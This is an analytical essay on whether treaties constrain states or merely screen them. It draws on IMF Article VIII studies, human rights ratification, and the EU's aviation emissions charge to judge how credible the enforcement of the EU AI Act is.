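Norway has ratified more human rights treaties than any other country, and most of the abuses those treaties forbid happen elsewhere. If a state behaves equally well before and after ratifying a treaty, its behaviour is not evidence that the treaty works. The treaty may only screen states, attracting those that would have complied anyway, or it may constrain them, making them comply when they would otherwise have stopped.

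The best-known dispute about this concerns a monetary treaty, because compliance with it is easier to measure. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons used data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for the others. After adjusting for economic differences, Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

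von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF first encourages members to remove their restrictions and only then urges them to sign. Comparing signatories with other states is therefore like testing a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who did not. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the few years before they did so.

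Some of the reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a state signs, one for whether signatories impose restrictions, and one for whether other states do. Her model lets the unexplained part of the decision to sign correlate with the unexplained part of each group's behaviour. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that whatever unmeasured factors led them to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. (For the other states it was −0.34, which could be due to chance.)

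With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a state's first year without them and had almost no effect from the second year on. Von Stein attributed 31% to 95% of the effect in the standard estimates to selection.

She still thought markets could learn something from signing, because becoming a signatory takes enough political effort to deter governments that do not intend to comply. On her account, this effort comes before signing, like a sunk cost. Simmons had instead attributed the signal to the damage a government's reputation would suffer if it later broke its promise, which is a tied-hands cost.

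Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise is embarrassing, governments that expect to break it will not make it, so the constraint produces the screening. A government may also remove restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for changes made before the government signed.

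They also found problems with von Stein's statistics. One of her variables marked every year after a state had signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly and made the model's estimates unreliable. When they removed her correction for selection and kept the rest of her model, the estimated effect one year after a state's last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between her estimate and Simmons's original 27 points therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time.

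Simmons and Hopkins then took 66 six-year periods in which a state signed in the fifth year and looked for similar periods, among 1,634 candidates, in which a state did not sign. They matched the periods on past restrictions and on the estimated probability of signing, using openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy as rough measures of political will. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

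The interval is wide enough to easily include von Stein's 13 points. Matching also balances only the factors researchers have measured, and she was mainly concerned with those they had not. It also seems to have changed which signatories were studied. In one of the matched samples, 66% of signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, so the 24-point estimate mostly describes governments that were not yet complying. If a state already complies when it signs, a treaty can constrain it only later, when it is tempted to stop. Overall, there is strong evidence that treaties screen and reasonable but imprecise evidence that they also constrain.

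If the EU joined an AI treaty whose duties already applied in Europe, it would be like a state that complies before it signs, so other governments would learn little from its first years of compliance.

Simmons later studied, with Nielsen, how other governments respond when a state ratifies a human rights treaty. *Rewards for Ratification* covers the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture, and the optional procedures that let individuals complain under each. They compared states that ratified with similar states that did not, controlling for how the governments treated people.

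Ratification brought almost no reward. Estimated changes in foreign aid over six years ranged from a loss of $0.66 per person to a gain of $1.25, and none was statistically significant. Trade agreements became about 2.5 points more likely after states ratified the Covenant or accepted the torture convention's complaints procedure, but trade itself did not detectably increase. Investment treaties became less likely in some cases, which Nielsen and Simmons could not explain. They searched thousands of EU press releases and American press briefings and found hardly any sign that ratification earned praise.

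A former head of the German foreign ministry's human rights department said that ratifying a treaty is very different from observing it. The US Congress seems to have taken the same view in 1975, when it banned economic aid to governments with severe human rights violations. It commissioned detailed reports on each country's conduct instead of relying on which treaties the country had ratified.

Foreign governments may have learned something from ratification even though they did not reward it, since a donor could believe a government was sincere and still give it no more money. But more than 170 states have ratified the Covenant, including many repressive ones, so ratification does little to distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones. Leaders who do not respect human rights may ratify for domestic reasons. Nielsen suggested to MIT News that some semi-autocratic leaders do it to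 appease a growing opposition without giving up power. This is less of a problem for the AI Act, because very few governments have passed anything like it.

### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

The EU's emissions trading system limits the total amount of carbon dioxide that covered companies can emit. Each company has to surrender one allowance for every tonne it emits, and can buy more allowances or sell the ones it doesn't need. In 2008 the EU decided to include all flights to and from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) in the system. From 2012 an American airline flying from San Francisco to London, which was then in the EU, would need allowances for the whole journey, including the part over the United States.

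The airlines received most of their allowances free, so the charge was small compared with the price of a ticket. American airlines challenged the law in court, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011. Most foreign airlines then began to comply. The Commission said in May 2012 that only ten airlines, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to report their emissions.

Their governments were the main obstacle. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Airbus complained that China was holding up orders for its aircraft. The US Congress passed a bill to let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. On 12 November 2012, before President Obama had signed it, the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by suspending the charge for intercontinental flights. Flights within the European Economic Area stayed in the system.

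The Commission justified the suspension by pointing to progress at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. ICAO's council had agreed three days earlier to set up a high-level group on a global scheme. In October 2013 its assembly resolved to design one, and in October 2016 it agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

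CORSIA is less strict than the European system. From 2028 airlines will have to offset emissions above 85% of their 2019 level, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*. Suppose an airline's emissions rise from 100 units in 2019 to 110 in 2028, and the rest of the industry grows at the same rate. The airline would have to buy credits for 25 units. Under the EU's original plan, it would have needed allowances for all 110 if all its flights had used European airports. CORSIA also has no cap on total emissions, so they can keep growing as long as airlines buy enough credits.

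The EU's contribution to this result is uncertain. Governments had discussed market measures at ICAO since the late 1990s without agreeing on a global scheme, and then committed to one within two years of the start of the European charge. The timing suggests the charge put pressure on the negotiators. But the airlines also wanted a single global scheme instead of several regional ones, and the 2015 Paris climate agreement made it harder for governments to leave aviation out.

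The EU's threat and its retreat could both have helped. Suppose, with invented figures, that the European charge would cost another government 3, a global scheme 1, and no scheme nothing. That government will accept the global scheme if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the EU will otherwise bring back the charge. The EU therefore did not have to convince other governments that it certainly would. Suspending the charge let them negotiate without seeming to give in, provided they still thought the EU might resume it.

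That became harder to believe each time the EU extended the suspension, in 2014, 2017 and 2023. In the example, once the perceived chance falls below a third, other governments have no reason to accept a global scheme, let alone a stricter one. This fits what happened, though other explanations are possible. The EU's threat probably helped governments agree on a scheme, and the suspension probably made the talks easier, but the scheme was less strict than the EU wanted.

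EU law preserved part of the threat. It required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough and, if not, to propose charging flights from Europe to other parts of the world "as appropriate". The Commission judged that ICAO had not, and on 17 July it proposed charging flights that leave the European Economic Area for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029. The charge would cover flights from Paris to Dubai but not from Paris to New York or Beijing.

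Officials told the Financial Times that the Commission had originally planned to charge all departing flights, according to Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026). The Commission's transport, industry and trade departments objected, partly because they feared retaliation. Euronews' *European aviation sector warns Brussels climate targets could cause 'international backlash'* (2026) reported that Europe's own aviation industry had warned of such a backlash in June. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that the proposal would exclude about 47% of European aviation emissions and forgo €4.2 billion in potential revenue.

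The radius is also meant to cover Istanbul and Dubai, where airlines might otherwise route passengers to avoid the charge. Still, the United States and China learned in 2012 that the EU would give way to enough pressure, and the EU seems to have planned around that in 2026. Even the smaller proposal has met objections from ICAO and from IATA, the airlines' association. In October 2026 IATA called on governments to reinforce CORSIA, in *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026).

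The retreat was evidence of weak resolve, but not good evidence that the EU cared little about the climate. European airlines still paid for their emissions on flights within Europe, and European power stations and factories still paid for theirs. An observer could judge how seriously Europeans took climate change from the charges they imposed on themselves.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

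| | What the rule-maker gives up | Reach over others | Retaliation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | Nothing for most members, good relations with an ally for a few | Can refuse to host weapons or assist | Diplomatic pressure | 75 parties, none with nuclear weapons |
| Human rights treaties, for states that already comply | Little | None | None | Almost no rewards from other states |
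| Aviation charge | A real cost to European airlines | All flights to and from Europe | Bans on compliance, delayed aircraft orders | Suspension, then a weaker global scheme |
| EU's AI Act | A small chance of leading in AI | All general-purpose models on the EU market | Tariff threats, mostly over other digital laws | Developers answer questions, no known fines |

The aviation charge is the closest match to the AI Act. Both reach foreign companies through access to the European market, which also produces the Brussels effect, and in both cases companies were more willing to comply than their governments were to let them. The main difference is that the EU has large airlines and an aircraft manufacturer, so foreign governments could see that the charge burdened its own industry too, but it has no comparable AI industry. The UK's arrangement with developers does not match any of the three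 cases, because it depends on the developers' consent and so gives their governments little to retaliate against.

AI changes quickly, which weakens all these comparisons. A norm that takes a generation to spread would come too late for most of the AI models it was meant to govern. The EU adopted its aviation law in 2008, and the mandatory phase of CORSIA starts in 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* (2026). Airliners often fly for longer than those nineteen years, so the rules still apply to much the same technology. The EU's compute threshold for AI was near the frontier when legislators agreed on it, but Mistral had probably passed it within eight months.

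Speed also changes how observers should interpret a retreat. When the EU suspended the aviation charge, airlines emitted some extra carbon, which Europe could in principle make up for by cutting more elsewhere. If the EU suspended its duties for systemic-risk models for four years, developers could release several generations of models, and nobody could undo a catastrophe. A seriously worried government would therefore resist such a suspension harder. If the EU agreed to one under similar pressure, this would be stronger evidence of low concern than its retreat on aviation was.

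The aviation charge covered hundreds of airlines, and each had to land in Europe to carry passengers there, so the EU could have grounded an aircraft whose owner refused to pay. A frontier developer can serve Europeans from a data centre abroad. Its government is also likely to care more about it than about any single airline, because few companies could replace it. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a small regulator can get to know them much better than it could know hundreds of companies.

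A regulator's conduct is also harder for outsiders to judge when it oversees few companies. Every airline calculates its emissions from the fuel it burns and needs an allowance for each tonne, and everyone could see when the EU suspended the charge. Under the AI Act, the AI Office decides whether a particular developer has reduced its risks enough, and much of that discussion is confidential. If the office accepted weaker safeguards because it feared tariffs, foreign governments might not be able to tell this from an honest technical judgement that the safeguards were good enough.
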